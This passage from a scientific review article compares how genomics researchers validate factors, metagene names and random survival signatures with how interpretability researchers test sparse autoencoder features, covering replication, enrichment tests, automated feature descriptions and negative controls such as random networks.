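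The difference came from the mix of samples. Liver tissue and liver cancer made up 3.9% of the new collection but only 1.2% of the old one. Lenz and colleagues removed liver samples in steps and reran PCA each time. With 70% or 80% of them left, the fourth component separated liver and muscle together from the other samples. With 60% or fewer, it had no clear biological meaning. When they selected 1,394 samples with roughly the same mix of tissues as the old collection, the first three components became almost identical to the old ones. Two datasets can therefore produce the same components partly because they contain similar proportions of each tissue.

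The missing factors were still in the data. Lenz and colleagues subtracted the first three components from the old collection and ran PCA on its colorectal, ovarian and liver cancers alone. The new components clearly separated the three cancers, which the first three components had not. Without refitting, the new components also separated these cancers in the new collection. Information about a patient's sex can be even harder to find. In 208 lymphoma samples, most of it was in components 20 to 33, because very few genes differ between the sexes.

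PCA is especially sensitive to the mix of samples because it ranks factors by variance. But an SAE's loss is also an average over its training data, so a concept that appears in few texts has little influence on the dictionary.

### Cancer subtypes that did not hold up

Doctors want to divide each type of cancer into subtypes that respond to different treatments. Researchers often look for these subtypes with consensus clustering, which works like Brunet and colleagues' method but usually repeats the clustering on random subsets of the samples. Clean blocks in the consensus matrix seem to show that the subtypes are real.

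A consensus matrix can have clean blocks even when the data contain no groups. Simulated tumours can have the same correlations between genes as real glioblastomas, an aggressive brain cancer, while forming one continuous cloud. Consensus clustering still divided a typical simulated dataset into four groups that looked as distinct as the four subtypes reported for the real tumours. Correlated genes stretch the cloud in certain directions, so each run tends to cut it in similar places. A clean consensus matrix is therefore poor evidence for the glioblastoma subtypes, though they may still be real, since the real data showed more structure than the simulated data on other measures.

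Several research groups had reported four subtypes of high-grade serous ovarian cancer, the most common and aggressive form of the disease. To test whether these subtypes reappear across populations, Way, Rudd and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Cross-Population Analysis of High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancer*, separately clustered five datasets with 1,561 tumours from the United States, Japan and Australia. Earlier studies had excluded about 8% to 15% of tumours because they didn't fit a subtype well, but this study included them. For each cluster, the researchers calculated how strongly each of 10,930 genes differed from its level in the other tumours, then correlated these lists across datasets.

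Two of the clusters matched well in four of the datasets. With three clusters per dataset, the correlations between corresponding clusters ranged from 0.65 to 0.90. With four clusters, the lowest correlation fell to 0.51, and the weaker matches involved the "immunoreactive" and "differentiated" subtypes, which tended to merge when there were only three clusters. Way and colleagues conclude that the data support two or three subtypes but not four. The evidence against a fourth subtype is not overwhelming, since most of the correlations were still high. The fifth dataset is a bigger puzzle, because its clusters matched the others poorly regardless of how many clusters were used. Way and colleagues suspect contaminated samples or incorrect tumour grades but could not confirm either.

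They also found that 18 borderline tumours, a much less dangerous type, were probably the source of some of the earlier support for four subtypes. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American project, had not removed these tumours when it reanalysed the Australian data. The cophenetic correlation was higher for four clusters than for three when they were included, but removing them raised the value for three, and four no longer had the advantage.

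*CoINcIDE*, which introduces a method for finding subtypes across datasets, also found three clusters. *Recent Advances in Integrative Multi-Omics Research in Breast and Ovarian Cancer* cites several more studies in which the four subtypes were inconsistent across platforms and populations.

As a control, Way and colleagues shuffled each gene's values among the tumours. Clustering still found groups within each shuffled dataset, but the groups no longer matched across datasets, so a comparison between datasets is a stricter test than any check within one. But shuffling also destroys the correlations between genes, as Way and colleagues acknowledge, so it is a weaker control than the artificial glioblastomas. If tumours in two countries varied along the same continuous scale, clustering could divide both sets of tumours at similar points and produce matching groups. Reproducible clusters therefore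 need not be separate diseases, and Way and colleagues suggest that the two less consistent subtypes may be steps along a continuum.

### What counts as new data for an SAE?

Researchers can test an SAE feature on more text from the same source, on another kind of text, in another layer or in another model. Some of these tests are much more independent than others.

The least demanding test is whether features reappear in more text from the same source. Ghosh and colleagues compared small training runs with a reference run on 500 million activations. All the activations came from one web corpus, so they measured whether an SAE had enough data, not whether its features would appear in other kinds of data. The table gives the percentage of features with a strict match in the reference SAE. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features across tokens instead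 of the number at each token.

| Model | SAE type | 5 million activations | 50 million activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 15% |

Even these figures may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues list three examples of matched features, and in two of them the features have the same index in both SAEs (feature 2782 matches feature 2782, for instance). With more than 16,000 features in each dictionary, this is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, features that barely changed during training would match simply because they started out the same.

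The examples also show why a match needs a minimum similarity. The matching procedure assigns every feature a partner, even if no good one exists. It paired a feature for medical topics with one that responded to mathematical expressions and computer code, and their average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.6.

Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs on the same number of activations, chosen to be far apart from one another rather than sampled at random. These SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately, but in 79% of comparisons a language model could describe their features better. How interpretable an SAE seems therefore depends partly on which activations it is trained on.

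An SAE trained on a different kind of text can learn a substantially different dictionary, which makes this a harder test of whether features reappear. A 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues found no features for refusing a request in SAEs trained on general text from a model's original training, but did find them in SAEs trained on chat data. Similarly, the liver component appeared only when the collection had enough liver samples. A safety researcher therefore can't conclude from a missing feature that the model lacks the concept.

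O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, recommend training SAEs on one domain for this reason. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. They also had features for specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope features that O'Neill and colleagues list for comparison include ones for "often" and for forms of the verb "get".

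Much of this advantage is expected, since the specialized SAEs were tested on their own subject. The training data were also narrower than medicine as a whole, with about 183,000 examples coming from a single collection of entrance exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues sensibly put everything into a uniform format so that the SAE would not need many features for the structure of the text, but a concept that always appears in the same kind of exam question may still share a feature with other parts of that question. A good check would be to run the SAE unchanged on hospital notes, where a real feature for mononucleosis should still respond to the disease. Lenz and colleagues did something similar when they applied directions from one collection to another without refitting them.

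Different layers of one model provide only partly independent evidence, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers share much of their content. Finding the same feature in two neighbouring layers is more like measuring the same tumours with a second instrument than studying new patients. Comparing layers can still show how many of them a feature persists through.

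In interpretability, the closest equivalent to a new group of patients is a separately trained model. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Michael Lan and colleagues, which found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models. This is encouraging, but weaker than finding the same features in each model. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found also occupied a similar region in every SAE, although the individual features did not match.

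Even a close match between models can have a trivial explanation. If researchers match features by where they activate on the same text, any two features that respond to the word "the" will match almost perfectly, whatever the models do with that word. As with GC content, the agreement comes from a property of the data shared by every experiment. A match is more informative if the features depend on meaning, for example if both respond to sarcasm but not to the same words used sincerely.

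## What does a factor's name prove?

When a factor keeps recurring, researchers want to know what it represents. Biologists might name a metagene "interferon response", and interpretability researchers might briefly describe a feature as "plural nouns". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a feature's description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves, and a metagene's name deserves the same caution. The two fields test these hypotheses differently, and each field's test misses something.

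### Naming a metagene from its top genes

To name a metagene, a biologist usually starts with the genes that have the largest weights in it, perhaps the top 100, then compares this list with thousands of curated gene sets, each for one pathway, process or cell type. The most widely used source is the Gene Ontology (GO), which links genes to a hierarchy of terms such as "cell cycle". The biologist names the metagene after the gene set that overlaps most significantly with the list.

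An enrichment test calculates how surprising the overlap is. Suppose there are $N$ genes in total, $K$ of them in the pathway and $n$ in the top list. If the list were a random draw, the probability that it shares at least $x$ genes with the pathway would be

$$P(X \ge x)=\sum_{i=x}^{\min(n,K)}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If a pathway contains 200 of 20,000 genes, or 1%, we would expect a top list of 100 genes to include one of them by chance. The probability of including eight or more by chance is about 7 in a million.

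That figure is for one pathway. If the biologist tests 5,000 pathways of this size, the expected number that share eight or more genes by chance is 0.037, so the result is still fairly convincing. Seven shared genes would not be convincing, because the expected number rises to 0.33. Four shared genes would pass the usual 5% threshold in a single test, but about 90 of the 5,000 pathways would share that many by chance. Testing every pathway against each of 30 metagenes means 150,000 tests, and one of those would probably reach eight shared genes by chance. Way and colleagues used a corrected threshold and assigned each factor the most strongly enriched gene set that passed it.

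A factor can get a poor name even when the p-value is correct. In the example, the top 100 genes and the pathway's 200 genes have only eight in common. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 16 interacting proteins, eight of which have the GO label "protein ubiquitination", a way of tagging proteins that often marks them for destruction. But the most significant term for the cluster was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion", because three of the five human genes with that label were in the cluster. If 16 genes were drawn at random from 20,000, the probability of getting at least three of those five would be about 4 in a billion, yet the term is unrelated to what most of the cluster does.

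### Correlated genes and the wrong null hypothesis

The formula assumes that each gene enters the top list independently of the others. But genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together, so they often enter the list together or not at all. This makes large overlaps much more common than the formula predicts.

Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, measured the size of this error. They simulated 10,000 genes in two groups of ten people, with no real difference between the groups. The genes formed 100 sets of 100, and only genes in the same set were correlated. For each simulated dataset, they listed the genes that seemed to differ between the groups and ran an enrichment test on every set. All significant results were therefore false positives. The table shows how often they occurred at three significance thresholds:

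| Correlation within a gene set | Threshold 5% | Threshold 0.1% | Threshold 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 9.7% | 6.7% |

With a correlation of 0.5, results at the 1-in-100,000 level appeared 2,400 times as often as they should have. The overlap of eight genes in the worked example could easily be such a result.

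Goeman and Bühlmann point out that the same problem affects gene clusters found without any group labels. Metagenes should be at least as vulnerable, because factorization looks for genes that vary together. For example, if poor sample quality reduced the measured expression of a whole pathway, researchers could name the metagene for sample quality after that pathway.

They also distinguish two null hypotheses. The competitive null hypothesis is that genes in the set differ between the groups no more often than other genes do. The self-contained one is that no gene in the set differs. Tumours differ from normal tissue in so many genes that the self-contained hypothesis may be false for nearly every pathway, while the competitive one can still be true for most of them. The enrichment test addresses the competitive hypothesis, and its sample size is the number of genes, not patients. Its p-value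 therefore indicates whether the result would hold for new genes in the same patients, but a real replication would measure the same genes in new patients.

Goeman and Bühlmann recommend testing the self-contained hypothesis by shuffling the group labels among the patients and repeating the analysis, which leaves the correlations between genes intact. This advice is hard to apply to a metagene because there are no group labels to shuffle. A metagene can also give some weight to thousands of genes, so the hypothesis that a pathway has no weight at all is rarely worth testing. The competitive question is the natural one here, so it is safer to use the p-value to rank candidate names than to interpret it as a probability of error.

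### Names change with the database

An enrichment test can only return a name that is already in the database. Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, found that, excluding labels assigned automatically by software, 16% of human protein-coding genes had 58% of the Gene Ontology labels in 2015, and about a third had none. The skew reflects what biologists choose to study. The tumour suppressor gene *TP53* had more than 7,700 publications, while seven of the 11 genes in a successful blood test for sepsis had fewer than ten each. A metagene may therefore get its name from a few well-studied genes, even if its less-studied genes matter more.

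Tomczak and colleagues also tested how much the names depend on the year. They took lists of genes whose activity is higher or lower in 92 diseases and ran the same enrichment analysis with GO versions from 2004 to 2015. They measured agreement between two versions as the number of terms significant in both divided by the number significant in either. When they combined the 2015 hierarchy of terms with gene labels from 2010 or earlier, the median agreement with the latest results was at most 0.1.

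For influenza, the 2004 version of GO gave four significant terms, none related to immunity, whereas the 2015 version gave 112. Biologists had known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, but GO had no term for the response to interferon-gamma until 2008. By 2011 only 15 genes had that label, and two of them were among the 967 influenza genes. In 2012 the number of labelled genes rose to 87 and the term became significant. Tomczak and colleagues attribute the increase to research that followed the 2009 flu pandemic.

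According to *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations*, an earlier study by Groß and colleagues found that results were surprisingly stable if a similar term counted as a match. Tomczak and colleagues counted only identical terms, which exaggerates the change, but they also covered 11 years, while Groß and colleagues compared versions at most four years apart. Counting similar terms as matches wouldn't remove the change in the influenza result, because the early version returned nothing about immunity. Much of the drift comes from updating the database as biologists learn more. A metagene with no name, or a strange one, is therefore worth testing again a few years later.

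### Reading a feature from its inputs

Individual activation dimensions, unlike individual genes, mean little, so interpretability researchers have to interpret a feature from the inputs that activate it. Because there are millions of features, they need a language model to read those inputs.

This is automated interpretation, which OpenAI researchers introduced for single neurons in 2023. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAEs and added cheaper ways to score the results. One language model sees texts that activate the feature and writes a short description. A second model sees only the description and some new texts, and has to predict where the feature is active. There are three common ways to score its predictions:

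- In simulation, the model estimates the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations.
- In detection, it decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and it decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

In one respect, testing a feature's description is better than testing for enrichment, because the description has to predict something new, while an enrichment test makes no prediction about new samples. But enrichment has the advantage of using gene sets from other people's experiments, whereas a feature's description comes entirely from the texts chosen to produce it.

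A feature's description depends heavily on which texts the describing model is given. Suppose a feature responds strongly to poodles and weakly to all other pets. A model given only the strongest examples will describe it as a poodle feature, although most of its activations are on other pets. Recent pipelines therefore sample weaker activations too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scoring model has to predict how strongly each document activates the feature, so a description that fits only the top examples gets a low score.

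The test items can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Texts that don't activate a feature also need marked tokens, but the software had marked too many, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating texts. A rule that was given the number of marks in the inactive texts, but not the description, reached an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over active and inactive texts. The language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838.

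Chen found no sign that the language models had exploited the number of marks, so the published scores may not be inflated. But a score of 0.838 is hard to interpret when one can do better without the description. A test on passages cut at random positions was more convincing. Another model's predictions from the descriptions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations, compared with 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. The descriptions therefore contain real information about their features, though on this evidence not much.

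### Descriptions that are too broad

A description can get a high detection score and still be seriously wrong. Suppose one passage in 100 mentions a dog, and a feature is active on only a tenth of those passages, the ones about labradors. A language model describes the feature as "dogs". In a detection test with equal numbers of activating passages and random inactive ones, this description correctly classifies every activating passage and roughly 99% of the inactive ones, because few random passages mention dogs. It scores about 99.5%, although it is wrong about nine out of ten passages that mention a dog. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes the test harder by adding inactive passages on which a similar feature is active, which here might be passages about poodles.

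Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps directly. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it activates on a text similar to those known to activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating texts and asked it to write ten more of the same kind, then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They didn't give the model the feature's description, because a bad description would make a sensitive feature seem insensitive.

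They applied this to an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for automated interpretation, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the failed texts to be indistinguishable from the feature's original activating texts. The figure was 83% for texts that did activate the feature, so poor writing by the language model doesn't explain the failures.

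Only 6% of the interpretable features fell at or below the halfway mark. But Tian and colleagues had excluded 79% of the features they sampled from this SAE because the features were too rare or often stayed off when their own activating texts were shortened. The excluded features may well be worse. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, as we would expect from feature absorption.

A label can accurately describe a feature without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted the labels that experts had written for 722 features in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. According to the experts' notes, these features differed, with one active mainly in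 algebra and another in several languages.

The 82% is probably not typical of a whole dictionary. Many of the labels concern singular and plural words, so the collection seems to cover a narrow range of concepts. Some features may also share a label because they carry the same information in neighbouring layers. Even so, a detection test scores each feature separately, so it can't reveal that a feature's description fits a hundred others. McCann proposes asking the scoring model to distinguish texts that activate one feature from texts that activate only its closest neighbour. He has not yet tried this with a language model.

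The wording of a description can still indicate whether a feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only descriptions, and it classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy, presumably because unstable features often respond to spelling.

Some researchers are trying to make descriptions more precise. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free text with a structured language, which gave equally accurate and more consistent descriptions. This brings SAE labels closer to the fixed vocabulary of GO, though a fixed vocabulary doesn't prevent two features from sharing a label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an AI agent propose competing descriptions and write prompts to test them, and report better results than from descriptions written in one attempt.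 Testing descriptions seems more promising, because a prompt about poodles would show that a labrador feature doesn't represent dogs in general.

### When language models name gene sets

Biologists have started to use language models for naming too. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the genes for 1,000 GO terms, without the terms themselves. About 60% of its names closely matched the official ones, and another 13% matched a broader concept. They also asked the model for a confidence score and told it not to name a set if its confidence was zero.

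The option to decline proved useful on sets of random genes. GPT-4 declined to name 87% of them, while a standard enrichment test found nothing significant for 73%. The test found a significant term for the other 27%, well above the 5% that its correction for multiple testing is supposed to allow. The four other language models, including GPT-3.5, were too confident about random sets. When half the genes came from a real set and half were random, the enrichment test nearly always returned a significant term, but GPT-4 became less confident. A biologist trying to detect a pathway might prefer the test's response, while one trying to describe the whole list might prefer GPT-4's.

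Hu and colleagues then used 300 gene clusters from real experiments. They measured how well each name fitted by dividing the number of genes shared by the cluster and the name by the number in either. The table shows how many clusters had a name that met each minimum:

| Minimum overlap | GPT-4 | Enrichment test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 229 |
| 10% | 42 | 33 |
| 20% | 21 | 4 |

GPT-4 named fewer clusters, but more of its names fitted well. For the 16 proteins that the enrichment test had linked to pancreatic juice, it suggested regulation of a particular group of ubiquitin enzymes. Its explanations contained mistakes, and reviewers could fully verify 88% of the sentences they checked.

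*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tried to catch such errors by having GPT-4 check its own claims against biological databases. Of 15,903 claims about 1,106 gene sets, the databases supported 84% and contradicted 8%. The average similarity between GPT-4's names and the official GO names rose only slightly, from 0.689 to 0.705. These checks also bring back the bias toward well-studied genes, because the databases contain little about the others.

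A language model may name a gene set well because it remembers the literature. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested recent models on multiple-choice questions about gene expression experiments without giving them the data. On nine questions, Claude and GPT models got 85% right. When the researchers replaced the gene names with arbitrary codes, accuracy fell to 22% and 20%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Remembering what genes do is a legitimate way to name a known pathway, but it helps less with a program that nobody has described.

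A model that describes SAE features can't look up an activation dimension in this way, so it has to find the common theme in the texts. It may find a theme where none exists, and McCann cites evidence that descriptions score about as well for SAEs trained on networks with random weights. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* prompts the model for a one-sentence description of every feature. Letting the model decline, as Hu and colleagues did, would be an easy improvement, and mixing in texts from unrelated features would show whether it declines when it should.

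## Would a meaningless factor have passed the same test?

A good score for a factor means little if a meaningless factor would have scored as well. Researchers can check this with a negative control, which puts a deliberately meaningless factor through the same test. Hu and colleagues did this for naming by asking GPT-4 to name sets of random genes. The best-known negative control in genomics involves patient survival instead of names.

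### Random genes that predict survival

Cancer researchers often study a mechanism in mice or cell cultures, find a set of genes whose expression changes with it (a signature), and show that the signature predicts how long patients survive. They then conclude that the mechanism matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested the survival prediction step using data from 295 breast cancer patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute (NKI).

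The test computed the first principal component of each signature's genes, split the patients at the median, and compared the death rates of the two halves. The first three signatures tested had no plausible connection to breast cancer, yet all three were associated with survival. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from the brains of mice that had suffered social defeat, and one from skin cells at different places on the body.

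These examples were typical, since 67% of 1,890 gene sets from all areas of biomedicine had a significant association with survival at the 5% level. When Venet and colleagues replaced each set with the same number of random genes, 77% had a significant association. So did more than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes, and 26% of single genes.

They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Of the 47, 42 were associated with survival. But 28 did not beat the best 5% of their random sets (the main text implies 29), and 11 did worse than the median random set. The usual p-value tests only whether a signature is related to survival at all, and almost everything in these data is.

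### One axis behind the predictions

The cause is cell division. Tumours with many dividing cells tend to be more dangerous, and division affects the expression of a great many genes. To measure division, Venet and colleagues used PCNA, a gene for a protein that helps copy DNA. They selected the 131 genes (1% of the total) whose expression in 36 normal tissues correlated most strongly with that of PCNA, and called this set meta-PCNA. A tumour's meta-PCNA index is the median expression of these genes.

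In the NKI tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated significantly with the index. A simple calculation shows why large random sets then predict so well. Suppose that every gene has a correlation of $r$ with cell division and that the genes are otherwise independent. The average of $n$ such genes has a correlation with cell division of

$$\sqrt{\frac{nr^2}{nr^2+1-r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.3$, the correlation is 0.3 for one gene, 0.71 for ten and 0.95 for 100. The noise of individual genes averages out and the shared signal remains. Genes that become less active in dividing cells help too, because a principal component can give them negative weights. A random set of 100 genes therefore measures cell division well, even though the choice of genes is meaningless.

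Some earlier studies tried to rule out this explanation by deleting known cell-cycle genes from their signatures. Venet and colleagues did the same with a signature of embryonic stem cells. The remaining genes were still far more correlated with the index than the average gene, because the signal extends well beyond the genes that biologists associate with cell division.

Their own remedy was to regress each gene's expression on the meta-PCNA index and keep only the residual, plus the gene's mean. The association with survival then dropped sharply for most of the 47 signatures, although a few remained strong. Any procedure that damages the data would also weaken the associations, so they repeated the adjustment after shuffling the index among the patients. This time the associations held, which shows that the information in the index had caused the drop.

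Adjusting for proliferation can hide a real effect if a mechanism kills patients by making their tumours divide faster. Venet and colleagues therefore don't claim that proliferation drives breast cancer, or that the signatures are useless to doctors. A signature can predict survival accurately without supporting the proposed explanation of why it does.

### Do the results hold in a second cohort?

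*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus, 2013) raises several objections, one of which is that a real signature has a direction. If a stem cell signature is supposed to predict a worse outcome, it should not count as a success when patients with that signature live longer. Liu and colleagues estimate that this requirement would halve the number of random sets that pass, and halve it again for signatures that contain both genes that should go up and genes that should go down. But after both halvings, about 19% of the random sets would still pass, nearly four times the 5% expected from a test without this problem.

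They also argue that a real signature should work in several cohorts, whereas a random one that does well in one should fail in others. Venet and colleagues had already repeated their main analyses on a second cohort, with up to 393 patients, and with relapse as well as death as the outcome:

| | NKI, death | NKI, relapse | Second cohort, death | Second cohort, relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene sets from all fields associated with outcome | 67% | 56% | 52% | 45% |
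| Published signatures that beat the best 5% of random sets | 40% | 35% | 29% | 31% |

The associations were weaker in the second cohort, so the NKI data exaggerate the problem somewhat. But even fewer published signatures beat the random sets in that cohort. The strengths of the 47 signatures' associations were also highly correlated between analyses (at least 0.97). Replication doesn't remove the confounder, because dividing cells predict a bad outcome in both cohorts. The GC content factor in colorectal cancer was also reproducible but misleading.

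Liu and colleagues tested the social defeat signature on further patients and found almost no effect. In three comparisons, the rate of death or metastasis in one group was about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1 times the rate in the other, compared with 2.4 times in the NKI data. But all these patients had HER2-positive tumours, which are a minority of breast cancers. Venet and colleagues had pointed out that proliferation predicts outcomes mostly in tumours with estrogen receptors, and many HER2-positive tumours lack those receptors. A signature that works only by measuring proliferation should do worse in such patients, so the result fits Venet and colleagues' explanation at least as well as it fits the objection.

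The two groups agree that the remedy is to compare a signature with random ones. Liu and colleagues compared their own 17-gene signature with 1,000 random signatures that had the same numbers of up and down genes. Their signature ranked 2nd, 12th and 2nd in three analyses. They recommend this comparison for every new signature.

Shuffling patients' outcomes instead of drawing random genes gives a different result. Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues (2019), in *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, kept the genes and shuffled the outcomes among the NKI patients, and 40 of 48 published signatures passed. Venet and colleagues had also confirmed most of the associations. Shuffling outcomes tests whether a signature is related to survival, while drawing random genes tests whether it is more closely related than other genes are. Goeman and Bühlmann's self-contained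 and competitive hypotheses differ in the same way, and a claim about a specific mechanism requires testing the competitive one.

Saberi Ansar and colleagues also report that most random signatures fail their test, even though 77% of them have significant p-values. This is probably because the test corrects both the real and shuffled p-values for multiple testing before comparing them. The correction creates many ties, which count against the signature, so the test is much stricter than ordinary shuffling.

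### Interpretable features in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found "active" regions in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks, where many methods return plausible explanations even when the weights are random.

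For SAEs, the main evidence comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, and another randomized those too. They trained TopK SAEs on each version, had a language model describe 100 features per SAE, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

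The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores then fell to nearly chance, which shows that the scoring method can give low scores to features that have no consistent relation to the text.

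A random network does preserve such a relation. Even with random embeddings, the word "file" has the same vector whenever it appears, and later layers process it in the same way. Sparse structure can also survive. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has new directions but the same sparse activations. Real networks are nonlinear, but in toy experiments a small random network left the data at least as sparse as before. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

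Like cell division in tumours, token identity is a real signal that is present nearly everywhere, and almost any method will find it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. So the two kinds of network produce different features, but the difference doesn't show up in the average interpretability score. Gerasimov and colleagues' stability measure also detected it, since most stable features disappeared when they used an untrained GPT-2.

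SAE researchers gave similar replies. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant agreed with Leo Gao, who has worked on SAEs at OpenAI, that the evaluation methods were at fault, not the SAEs. Another pointed out that all three example features from the random network in the paper's appendix responded to single tokens, and that such features are the easiest to describe. A third reported that Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who have both helped develop SAE benchmarks, considered the results valid but partly due to how the descriptions were produced and scored.

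These replies are mostly compatible with the paper, since Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones. That makes sense if the useful concepts, such as an attack on two pieces at once, are not visible in any single token. But if single-token features make a high score easy to get, as these replies suggest, then the high average scores in earlier papers were weak evidence too.

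### SAEs with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the network. They first checked whether SAEs find features that are known to exist. They planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the same number of features, with the right number active, and counted a planted feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it.

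When all planted features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic setting, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

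Good reconstruction is possible with the wrong features because 3,200 directions fill a 100-dimensional space densely, so some combination of 20 will come fairly close to almost any point. This test is harsher than a language model would provide, because the number of planted features active at once is a fifth of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7% in Korznikov and colleagues' main SAEs on real activations. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency problem was solvable, but the exact recovery rates probably don't carry over to real models.

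For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, they trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or near random values. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained. A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, with 0.5 as chance. Editing tests whether swapping feature activations can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

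| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparison is that random baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, no single baseline came this close on all three measures. The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder.

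Some of the gaps are also real. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated one SAE repeatedly to calculate how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For interpretability, the threshold was 0.016, about half the gap between 0.87 and 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues' own tests, with three seeds each, found trained SAEs significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. But the gaps are small, and if an SAE with random directions gets most of the score, then most of a trained SAE's score is not evidence for its directions.

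### What the frozen parts leave free

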